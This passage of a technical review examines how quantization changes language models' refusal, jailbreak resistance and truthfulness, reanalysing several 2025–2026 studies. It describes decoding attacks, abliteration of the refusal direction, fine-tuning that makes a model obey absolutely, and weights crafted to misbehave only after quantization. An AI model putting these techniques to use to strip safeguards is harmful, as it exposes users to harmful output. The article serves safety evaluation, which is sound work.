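# How Low-Bit Quantization Changes Refusal, Jailbreak Resistance and Truthfulness in Language Models

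## What quantization does to a model, and how safety is measured afterwards

Quantization stores the numbers inside a neural network with fewer bits than its developer used. A large language model consists almost entirely of weights, billions of fixed numbers that it multiplies its input by to compute a reply. Developers usually release these at 16 bits each, in a format called FP16 or BF16. A quantized copy holds them in 8, 4, 3 or even 2 bits. Most weights must be rounded to fit, so the copy is a slightly different model from the full-precision original.

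Models are quantized mainly to save memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) calculated in *GPTQ* that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 GB at 16 bits, more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time. Smaller models can likewise exceed the memory of smaller machines. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B takes 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a common 4-bit format, according to the *quantize* documentation for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer. In the same tests, the 4-bit version also generates text faster, at 72 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second compared with 29. Most of that speedup comes from reading less data, because the hardware has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that these memory transfers, rather than arithmetic, limit the speed on a consumer graphics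 card.

Developers normally run their safety tests on the original model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command and test only for capability, if at all. Sometimes the maker cannot test the copy. GrEarl (2026), in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, offers a copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.67 bits per weight but notes that they do not own enough hardware to run the 865 GiB model; other users supplied the runtime results.

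Slight fine-tuning, meaning further training on a little extra text, can weaken a well-behaved model's refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Q-resafe* that quantization alters the weights more than slight fine-tuning does, so it might weaken refusals too. This is a good reason to test the quantized model, but a weak basis for predicting the result, because the size of a change to the weights does not determine whether the model will refuse more or less, and studies disagree even about 4-bit models. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, but the evidence here concerns ordinary models.

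### One group of weights, rounded three ways

The simplest quantization scheme spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weights. If the weights are -0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45, the range is 0.75. Four bits can represent 16 values with 15 gaps between them, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 and the allowed values are -0.30, -0.25, -0.20 and so on up to 0.45. Three of the weights are already allowed values, but 0.12 lies between 0.10 and 0.15 and is rounded to 0.10. The file stores only the code 8 for this weight, and the software recovers the value as -0.30 + 8 × 0.05. In general, a weight *w* gets the code *q* = round((*w* − *m*) / *s*), where *s* is the step (the scale) and *m* is the lowest value (the offset), and the recovered value is *s* × *q* + *m*.

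| Original weight | 3 bits (8 levels) | 4 bits (16 levels) | 8 bits (256 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.30 | -0.30 | -0.30 | -0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 0.129 | 0.10 | 0.1206 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Step | 0.107 | 0.05 | 0.0029 |
| Largest possible error | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.0015 |

The weight 0.12 has a smaller error at 3 bits (0.009) than at 4 (0.02) because the coarser grid happens to have a level close by. The neighbouring weight, 0.05, has a larger error at 3 bits than at 4. Using fewer bits reliably widens the range of possible errors, but the error on any one weight depends on where the grid falls. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that if errors spread evenly across a step, their variance is the step squared over 12, and each added bit cuts it to about a quarter. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can have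 errors of similar average size and still differ in nearly every weight.

One extreme weight makes the grid coarser for all the others. Adding a fifth weight of 1.95 to the example increases the 4-bit step to 0.15, which is coarser than the earlier 3-bit step, and 0.05 is rounded to 0. Quantizers therefore divide each weight matrix into small groups, each with its own scale and offset. A group of 64 weights at 4 bits needs 256 bits for the codes, 16 for the scale and 16 for the offset, for a total of 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. At 4 bits, groups of 32 take 5.0 bits per weight, while 8-bit storage in groups of 64 takes 8.5.

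A format's name is a poor guide to how many bits per weight it uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp developers measured 3.16 bits per weight for Q2_K, 3.64 for Q3_K_S, 4.89 for Q4_K_M and 8.50 for Q8_0. The figure for a given format can also vary between models. Kaya gives 5.00 for Q4_K_M on much smaller ones. A "2-bit" GGUF build and a 2-bit build from a research method may differ by more than one bit per weight.

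### How each method chooses the stored values

The procedure in the table is round-to-nearest, applied group by group without sample text. Frantar and colleagues note that it works well at 8 bits but loses accuracy at stronger compression. Most other methods first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which errors matter.

AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. When Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs at 16 bits brought it back down to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights barely helped. Storing weights at different precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important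 weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. In the example above, doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25 and counts as 0.125 once the input is halved. This reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.005 without using more bits.

GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to cancel as much of the new error as possible. To preserve the layer's output on the sample text, it chooses stored weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the original matrix and X the layer's inputs. *G²PTQ* (2026) describes GPTQ and its variants as the de facto standard for quantization after training. Lin and colleagues object that GPTQ can fit the model too closely to the sample text, whereas AWQ uses only average input sizes from that text.

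The GGUF k-quants are llama.cpp formats. They divide weights into super-blocks of 256, split each super-block into smaller groups, and often store the groups' scales and offsets in low precision too. A level such as Q4_K_M mixes several storage types within one model, and the person making the file may also use an importance matrix, computed from sample text, to guide the rounding. Two files with the same level in their names can therefore hold different weights.

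*QUIK* (Ashkboos, Markov and colleagues, 2023) uses sample text to find the input columns with the largest values. It keeps up to 5% of columns, and the weights that multiply them, at higher precision and rounds most of the rest to 4 bits. It also moves the protected columns to the end of the matrix, where GPTQ's corrections accumulate, so the error is absorbed by weights that are not rounded.

Vector quantization stores several weights together. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) introduced AQLM, which learns several lists of short vectors, called codebooks, and represents each group of weights as a sum of one vector from each codebook. In the 2-bit configuration described in *Initialisation Determines the Basin* (2026), AQLM stores each group of eight weights as two 8-bit indices, which is 2 bits per weight,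 plus a small overhead for the codebooks. QuIP# first multiplies the weights by a rotation matrix to smooth out extreme values, then maps them onto a fixed lattice of points, so it doesn't need to learn a codebook.

Quantization-aware training adapts the model to low precision through further training. LLM-QAT updates all the weights while simulating the rounding. Chen and colleagues also put QLoRA in this category, although it freezes the 4-bit weights and trains only a small set of added ones. They class AQLM as having a fine-tuning step and AWQ as having none. This distinction matters when interpreting safety results because, after fine-tuning, a drop in refusal may come from the training text and have little to do with 4-bit storage.

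### Weights, activations and the attention cache

Most builds for home use quantize only the weights. *llama.cpp* stores the weights in low-bit form and converts them back when it computes with them, according to Qwen's documentation. The activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces for a given input, generally stay at 16 bits or more. Researchers write 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations as W4A16, and 8 bits for both as W8A8.

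Quantizing activations as well as weights speeds up the arithmetic, which helps when a server reads long prompts or answers many users at once. It is harder than quantizing weights alone because activations vary more widely in size. Ashkboos and colleagues report that some columns of activations reach 100 times the magnitude of others, so a grid shared by all the columns has few levels left to distinguish the values in the smaller ones. Software can also quantize the attention cache (or KV cache), whether or not the weights are quantized. This cache stores what the model computed for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute it, and it grows with the conversation.

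Quantization rounds the weights once, so the same rounding error applies to every prompt, whereas errors in the activations and the cache vary with the prompt. A good safety result for a W4A16 build is therefore weak evidence that a W4A4 build of the same model is safe.

### What the safety tests count

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals), that obtain a harmful answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a damaged model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) gave their human annotators a separate category for gibberish and repetition. The annotators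 put 0.69% of replies from the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this category, and 6.28% of replies from a 2-bit QuIP# build. A study that counts every reply without a refusal as a successful attack would count these replies as harmful.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Without a test for it, a model that refuses more of everything looks safer. XSTest, a common test, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. Even at full precision, the three small chat models that Kaya tested refused between 17% and 26% of these prompts in whole or in part.

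TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. In its single-answer form, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the true option a higher probability than any false one. The multi-answer form, MC2, has several true options and measures the share of total probability the model gives them.

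In BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022), a model reads about two people from different social groups and answers which of them did something that fits a stereotype. Half the items give enough information to answer, and for the rest the correct answer is "unknown". Among answers that name a person, the bias score is twice the share that match the stereotype, minus one. A score of 1 means that every such answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means that the answers lean neither way. For the items without enough information, the benchmark multiplies this score by the error rate. A model that guesses at random also scores about 0, so a quantized model can appear less biased when it has lost the ability to understand the question.

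All these measures are used to compare two builds on the same prompts. The shift is the change in the rate, in percentage points. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction, and it can be large even when the shift is zero. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests and let each model continue. The 8-bit builds, whose predictions on reference text had barely changed, reproduced the original's reply word for word only 8%, 35% and 7% of the time. The label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, yet no rate changed by more than 1.2 points. Many of these replies were close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance could change their label in either direction. Examples of prompts that the original refused and the quantized build answered are therefore weak evidence of harm, since as many may have changed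 the other way.

### Choosing an answer, writing one, and labelling it

Some safety tests are multiple-choice. SafetyBench, for instance, asks questions about safety with fixed options, and Kharinaev and colleagues counted the option the model scored highest as its answer. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but it tests whether the model can recognise the safe answer, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. They tested both the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an "abliterated" version, with the internal direction that mediates refusal removed. Both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench. When the two wrote free replies to harmful questions, human annotators rated 90.6% of the ordinary model's replies safe, but only 58.7% of the abliterated model's. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss deliberate damage to refusal, so an unchanged score after quantization is poor evidence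 that the model still refuses harmful requests.

Free-form replies have to be labelled, and the simplest method is keyword detection, in which a script looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It mislabels replies that apologise and then comply, and replies that refuse in unusual words. It also fails when the experimenter has written the opening of the reply, because that is where refusals normally appear.

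A judge model reads the request and the whole reply, and its reliability depends a good deal on the set-up. Kharinaev and colleagues found 92% agreement between Gemma 2 27B and human annotators, but a judge that called every reply safe would have agreed with the humans on about nine in ten replies from the original Llama. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Kaya reports kappas of 0.50 to 0.60 for a judge that agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies. For one model, the judge marked 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that hit a 128-token limit just as they began to comply. The judge required the harmful content itself to appear, while the human reader also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it.

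When a quantized model is compared with its original, a judge's constant bias mostly cancels out. Errors that differ between the two models are a bigger problem. Quantized models can produce longer or more garbled replies than their originals, and labels are least reliable for such replies.

Human labels are the usual reference, but they are also noisy. The five linguists in the Kharinaev study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In Kaya's study, the author was the only labeler.

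### When a safety loss is more than a capability loss

A quantized model is often slightly weaker overall. If it refuses less only because of this general decline, the capability checks that people already run would reveal the problem, and a separate safety test would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they attribute the larger safety losses of quantization methods applied after training to those methods' limited ability to preserve the model's general capabilities.

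The central question is whether that account is enough. A safety loss exceeds capability loss if refusal or truthfulness changes while general ability does not, or if they change differently. They change differently when, for example, a build refuses more while its accuracy falls, or when the build that lost the most ability is not the one whose refusals changed the most. A five-point fall in refusal and a 0.3 rise in perplexity are in different units, so subtracting one from the other can't show which loss is larger. A study can establish whether each measure changed by more than its own noise and whether the builds rank in the same order on both.

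The measured loss of general ability also depends on the test. In Kurt's tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at Q3_K_S, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the plausible continuation of a passage, fell only from 72.5% to 71.9%. The slightly larger Q3_K_L build lost 3.6 points on GSM8K and gained one point on HellaSwag. An auditor who found a five-point loss of refusal in the Q3_K_S build could therefore conclude either that refusal fell more than general ability or that it fell as part of the general decline, depending on the test chosen. Kaya ran no task benchmark and measured capability by the likelihood that a build assigns to the original model's replies to harmless prompts, which favours the original. Chen and colleagues used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which score the quality of written answers.

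A claim that something "does not move" also needs a bound, because a study with few prompts can easily find no significant change. Kaya calls two builds equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lies within five points of zero. With 100 prompts and 10% churn, that interval extends about 5.2 points each way even when the observed shift is zero, so a study of that size cannot show that refusal stayed the same.

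## Comparisons of quantization methods on harmful requests

Two papers from 2025 compare several quantization methods on the same models and the same harmful requests, so their results can show whether the method matters as well as the bit width. Kharinaev and colleagues found losses of 0 to 15 percentage points, and no method was best for both of their models. Chen and colleagues reported much larger losses, including a rise in attack success from 0.3% to 42.4% at 4 bits. Much of that rise comes from how they ran the test.

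### OpenSafetyMini

Kharinaev and colleagues built OpenSafetyMini from the English part of XSafety, a benchmark with 200 prompts for each of 14 safety scenarios. They found many of these prompts vague or ambiguous, which adds noise to comparisons. To filter them, they asked GPT-4o ten times per prompt to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to deflect or refuse, and dropped prompts that averaged below 50. They then read the rest and removed the poor ones by hand, which left 1,067 prompts.

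The filter keeps requests that GPT-4o predicted it would decline, so the set depends on one model's predictions about its own behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have discarded useful prompts without anyone reading them. But it made the test more sensitive. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the safety ratio, the share of replies judged safe, by 29.8 points on OpenSafetyMini, compared with 10.4 on XSafety.

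Five raters with degrees in linguistics labelled the replies of four Llama builds to all 1,067 prompts, with the order of the models shuffled for each rater. The majority label counted, and ties went to the more cautious label, such as unsafe over safe. Gemma 2 27B judged the remaining builds. It first answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was coherent and free of repetition, and then applied a safety rule written for the prompt's scenario. Kharinaev and colleagues report 92% agreement between this judge and the raters on "agreed-upon examples", which presumably exclude the replies that divided the raters.

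### The best 4-bit method depends on the model

The table shows the safety ratios according to the judge, with the shift on OpenSafetyMini in brackets.

| Build | Llama, XSafety | Llama, OpenSafetyMini | Mistral, XSafety | Mistral, OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.75% | 93.06% | 91.07% | 84.82% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 93.18% | 89.50% (−3.56) | 89.89% | 83.13% (−1.69) |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.21% | 93.25% (+0.19) | 83.21% | 76.38% (−8.44) |
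| QuIP#, 4 bits | 89.25% | 84.44% (−8.62) | 89.79% | 79.48% (−5.34) |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 91.50% | 89.03% (−4.03) | 87.54% | 77.88% (−6.94) |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 85.07% | 84.25% (−8.81) | 83.04% | 70.10% (−14.72) |

The safest 4-bit method depended on the model, so testing only Llama would have led to the wrong choice for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Kharinaev and colleagues chose as a model without safety alignment. QUIK was the safest for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. AWQ did best for Mistral but lost 3.6 points on Llama.

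The ratios are reported without error bars. If each build had been tested on a separate sample of 1,067 prompts, a difference between two builds would need to exceed roughly 2.4 points for Llama and 3.2 for Mistral to be statistically significant at the 95% level. All the builds answered the same prompts, which usually makes the true margin smaller. QUIK's gain on Llama, which amounts to two prompts, and AWQ's loss on Mistral are both within these margins. The gaps between AWQ and QUIK, 3.8 points on Llama and 6.8 on Mistral, exceed them.

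This reversal is better supported on Mistral, where QUIK also trails AWQ by 6.7 points on XSafety. On Llama, the two methods are level on XSafety and differ only on OpenSafetyMini. Kharinaev and colleagues present such differences as a strength of OpenSafetyMini, their new set, and report that AWQ's drop on Llama is 523% larger there than on XSafety. The drop is about 16 of 2,800 prompts on XSafety and 38 of 1,067 on OpenSafetyMini. The increase is real, but the percentage is so large mainly because the XSafety drop was so small.

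Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK preserves Llama's safety behaviour by keeping the most important weights at higher precision. But QUIK also protects weights in Mistral, where it did worst. More likely, the QUIK build of Mistral was badly damaged in general, since it also lost 6.5 points on SafetyBench and more accuracy than any other build on HotPotQA, a test of factual question answering. It is also unclear whether the QUIK builds rounded only weights. The main text describes weight-only quantization, while the appendix describes QUIK as rounding activations to 8 bits as well. If only the QUIK builds did this, the comparison mixes two kinds of quantization.

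At 2 bits, AQLM beat QuIP# by 4.8 points on Llama and 7.8 on Mistral. This comparison can't establish Kharinaev and colleagues' conclusion that vector quantization is the safest choice at this width, because they describe both of their 2-bit methods as vector methods, although their discussion calls QuIP# scalar. A fair test would need a 2-bit model quantized with a scalar method, which rounds each weight separately.

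The number of bits is a poor predictor of how quantized models rank on safety. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was about as safe as AWQ at 4 bits and safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. Going from 4 to 2 bits with QuIP# worsened Llama's score by only another 0.2 points, but it worsened Mistral's by 9.4.

### Unsafe replies and broken replies

The human labels, which cover only Llama, separate harmful answers from gibberish.

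| Llama build | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |
| Refusal removed, 16 bits | 58.67% | 37.03% | 2.75% | 1.53% |

2-bit QuIP# reduced the share of safe replies by 11.8 percentage points. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and errors by 5.6, so errors account for nearly half of the apparent safety loss. Excluding errors, the unsafe share still almost doubled, from 7.4% to 14.4% of the remaining replies. Deliberately removing the refusal direction increased unsafe replies by 29.7 points, about five times as much as 2-bit QuIP# did.

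The judge's estimate of the loss for the same build was 8.8 points. This falls between the two human figures, which are 11.8 points if broken and ambiguous replies count against the build and 7.1 if they are excluded. The difference matters most for Mistral, where the 2-bit QuIP# build has the largest drop in the study and there are no human labels to show how much of it comes from such replies.

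Other studies show how much broken replies can distort a safety score. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 450 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Their judge counted 56.7% of the original model's replies as compliant, and 77.6% of a 4-bit build's. They also flagged any reply in which more than 30% of the three-word sequences were repeats. This check flagged 3.1% of the original's replies and 42% of the 4-bit build's. When asked for an insult, for instance, the 4-bit build got stuck in a loop about "insinuating". Since 77.6% and 42% add up to almost 120%, at least 19.6% of the 4-bit build's replies must have been both compliant and repetitive by these measures. That is nearly as large as the whole rise in compliance, 20.9 points. Some of the rise may still come from harmful replies, but the published totals aren't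 enough to work out how much.

With the AWQ build of the same model, also at 4 bits, compliance rose by only 3.6 points, and 7.6% of replies were incoherent. In the larger Qwen3-4B, compliance fell by 3.7 points with AWQ and rose by 4.3 with the plainer 4-bit method, but with only 300 prompts, either change could be due to chance.

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct with SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The resulting model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two automatic classifiers scored it at 100% attack success. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded this quantized model from their later analysis, but a less complete failure would have been easier to miss.

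### A SafetyBench score is not a refusal score

The ordinary Llama and the version without its refusal direction both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, but the tie is partly a coincidence, because differences across the seven categories offset each other. Removing the refusal direction raised the score on questions about illegal activities from 46.4% to 70.5% and lowered the scores on ethics, mental health, physical health, and privacy and property by between 4.7 and 9.7 points.

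Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that loosening a model's safety constraints may help it reason about ethically difficult topics. That could be right, but the category scores do not track refusal. All five quantized Llama versions scored higher in the illegal activities category, and QUIK gained 18.1 points there while its share of unsafe free-form replies hardly changed. The model without refusal also scored higher, so an auditor cannot infer from a higher score either that a model is safer or that it has lost refusal.

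SafetyBench is more useful here as a rough measure of general ability. The Mistral builds rank in the same order on SafetyBench and OpenSafetyMini, apart from a tie between two builds in the middle. In the Llama ranking, only two neighbouring builds swap places. We would expect this pattern if much of the safety loss came from general damage, but five builds per model is thin evidence. The two Llama builds that swap places are a partial exception, because 2-bit AQLM lost more than 4-bit QuIP# on SafetyBench (14.1 points against 10.6) but less than half as much on OpenSafetyMini.

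A GPTQ build of the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested by Al Hakim and colleagues, is a much stronger exception. Its SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but attack success rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% on Do-Not-Answer and from 9.7% to 11.0% on HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. So a model's SafetyBench accuracy can also fall sharply while the model still refuses most of the requests it refused before.

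(The text of the Kharinaev paper states that 4-bit builds outperform the originals on SafetyBench on average. According to its table, only two of the six did, by 0.7 and 0.1 points, and the average fell for both models.)

### Where the 42.4% comes from

Chen and colleagues presented *Q-resafe* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The paper proposes a way to repair quantized models, but its first half assesses four quantization methods, AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, at 8 and 4 bits. It applies them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and tests the models with requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions.

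Before quantization, attack success was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. In the main results table, it is 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama and 39.1% for the 8-bit build. Llama's increase can't be attributed to AWQ alone, because the 0.3% comes from plain prompting and the AWQ figures come from a decoding attack. In a decoding attack, the tester varies how the model picks each next token until it gives a harmful answer, by changing the temperature (a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common), top-k (the model picks among the *k* likeliest tokens) and top-p (it picks among the likeliest tokens that together reach probability *p*).

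The running text gives a different starting point, with Llama's attack success rising from 29.8% to 42.4% with a temperature of 0.95. A later table clarifies these numbers by listing each sampling setting separately.

| Sampling setting (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Original | AWQ, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | +7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% | +4.5 |
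| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% | +12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% | +16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | +13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | +17.3 |

At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate was 29.8% for the unquantized original and 37.1% for the AWQ build. In the most damaging setting, top-p 0.7, the attack already succeeded 25.1% of the time against the original, and quantization added 17.3 points, bringing the rate to 42.4%. Averaged over the six settings, the shift at 4 bits was 11.8 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma.

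These losses are still substantial, and they appear in every setting for both models. They don't seem to be an artefact of keyword matching, because when Chen and colleagues checked the main figures with a trained classifier, they got 41.5% instead of 42.4% and 38.9% instead of 39.1%. Answer quality barely fell, from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so the replies were probably not broken.

The 8-bit results are harder to attribute to rounding. An 8-bit grid is about 17 times finer than a 4-bit one, so an 8-bit build should behave much more like the original. Yet the average shift for Llama at 8 bits was 10.0 points, about 85% of the shift at 4 bits, and for Gemma the two shifts were almost equal. One possible explanation is that the original and the AWQ builds were run under different conditions, such as different inference software or prompt formatting. The published tables cannot confirm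 or exclude this. Llama-2 may also be so fragile under this attack that any small disturbance matters, but that would not by itself explain why the shift is so consistently towards harmful answers.

Al Hakim and colleagues provide a partial check, since they also made a 4-bit AWQ build of Gemma-7B-Instruct. Its attack success rose from 5.4% to 8.0% on Do-Not-Answer and fell from 9.3% to 8.7% on HEx-PHI. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which Kharinaev and colleagues had found a 3.6-point loss with AWQ, attack success fell slightly on both sets. The only clear drops were in the share of safe replies in other languages. With AWQ, Llama's share fell by 5.6 points in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic, compared with 2.6 in English. Those drops may include broken replies rather than only unsafe ones, because the judge put nonsensical text into a separate invalid category. These results make a large general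 effect of AWQ on English requests unlikely, but they do not contradict a loss under a decoding attack on Llama-2, which Al Hakim and colleagues did not test.

### Fine-tuning as a second cause

Unlike AWQ, the other three methods in *Q-resafe* include fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data, which they call the assisting dataset. The benign version consists of ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The directly harmful version has ten harmful requests from AdvBench with harmful answers. The indirectly harmful version has ten examples without explicit toxicity that teach the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent.

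| 4-bit build | Benign data | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

All of these attack success rates are well above the original models' 0.3% and 9.2%. But training on harmful examples would make a 16-bit model easier to attack too. Readers can estimate by how much from an appendix table, which includes results for a 16-bit Llama fine-tuned on the same numbers of directly harmful examples.

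| Llama after fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| AQLM, 4 bits | 77.4% | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 71.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| QLoRA, 4 bits | 85.3% | 94.2% | 95.7% |

Fine-tuning alone on ten harmful examples raised Llama from 0.3% to 50%, and the quantized builds ended 21 to 35 points higher. With 100 examples, the difference shrank to between 1.6 and 15.4 points. Gemma's AQLM build ended at 66.0% with 100 examples, four points below the fine-tuned 16-bit model. Quantization may make a model easier to corrupt with a few harmful examples, but most of the rise in the harmful-data columns comes from the harmful data. The remaining gap doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the methods also train the model in different ways.

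For the indirectly harmful column, Chen and colleagues tested the builds with a system prompt that orders the model to be absolutely obedient, but they used a milder prompt for the other two columns. The jump from 18.5% to 75.5% for AQLM on Llama therefore reflects a different system prompt as well as different data. The 16-bit Llama reached 68.2% after the same ten epochs of training, which leaves 7.3 points to attribute to AQLM and about 15 to each of the other two methods.

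The appendix has no row for a 16-bit model fine-tuned on benign data, the most realistic case. That comparison is needed because fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakens a model's safety, though less than harmful data does, according to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The amount of training is also unclear, because the main text describes ten UltraChat samples and the appendix describes one pass over UltraChat. These results therefore don't show how much of the 18.5% for AQLM or the 42.3% for QLoRA comes from 4-bit storage.

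Most of the safety loss at 8 and 4 bits seems likely to come from the training rather than from rounding. With benign data, going from 8 to 4 bits raised the attack success rate on Llama by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, while switching between LLM-QAT and QLoRA changed it by about 25 points. If rounding were the main cause, the gap between 8 and 4 bits should be much larger. A fine-tuned 16-bit control would be far better evidence than this inference.

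These results also fit badly with Chen and colleagues' view that post-training methods lose more safety than quantization-aware ones. AQLM, which they class as post-training, is within five points of LLM-QAT on benign data. QLoRA, which they class as quantization-aware, is the worst method on Gemma and nearly tied with AWQ for the worst on Llama. They also say QLoRA excels at preserving utility, but its 4-bit builds have the lowest AlpacaEval scores in the table for both models.

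### Three bits and two bits

The later pages of *Q-resafe* extend the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat to lower widths, with UltraChat as the assisting data.

| Bit width | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 29.5% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

Attack success roughly doubled between 4 and 2 bits for all four methods. If each method's training stayed the same at every width, training can't explain that increase, which makes it the clearest evidence in the paper that precision itself matters. Chen and colleagues write that attack success rises most steeply between 4 and 3 bits. This is true for QLoRA and AWQ, but for AQLM and LLM-QAT it rose more between 3 and 2. They report no measure of answer quality at 3 or 2 bits, so it is unclear whether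 refusal fell faster than general ability. They also didn't count broken replies, which made up almost half of the 2-bit loss in the Kharinaev labels.

The AWQ column gives 17.4% at 4 bits, but the main results table gives 42.4% for the same model and method. Plain prompting would explain the lower figure, in which case quantization would have raised the score from the original model's 0.3% to 17.4%. But according to the appendix, methods without fine-tuning were tested with the decoding attack. The original model scored between 18.2% and 29.8% under that attack, so 4-bit AWQ would have made Llama slightly safer.

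The same ambiguity affects three other methods that Chen and colleagues tested before repairing them. Attack success was 19.2% with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, 23.9% with the 4-bit format NF4 and 35.2% with FP4, another 4-bit format. None of these involves fine-tuning, so they could have been the paper's cleanest test of rounding. All three show severe damage when compared with 0.3%, but only FP4 shows a clear loss when compared with the original under a decoding attack. Al Hakim and colleagues ran LLM.int8() on three newer or different models with matching baselines and found that attack success changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points.

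Some other numbers in *Q-resafe* are also inconsistent. For LLM-QAT on directly harmful data, the text gives 83.7% for Llama and 67.5% for Gemma, while the table gives 71.2% and 52.9%. The AlpacaEval scores of the 4-bit and 8-bit AWQ builds of Llama are swapped between two tables. These inconsistencies don't affect the direction of the main results, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure, and differences of a few points are too small to rank the methods.

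## Jailbreak tests and the effect of random sampling

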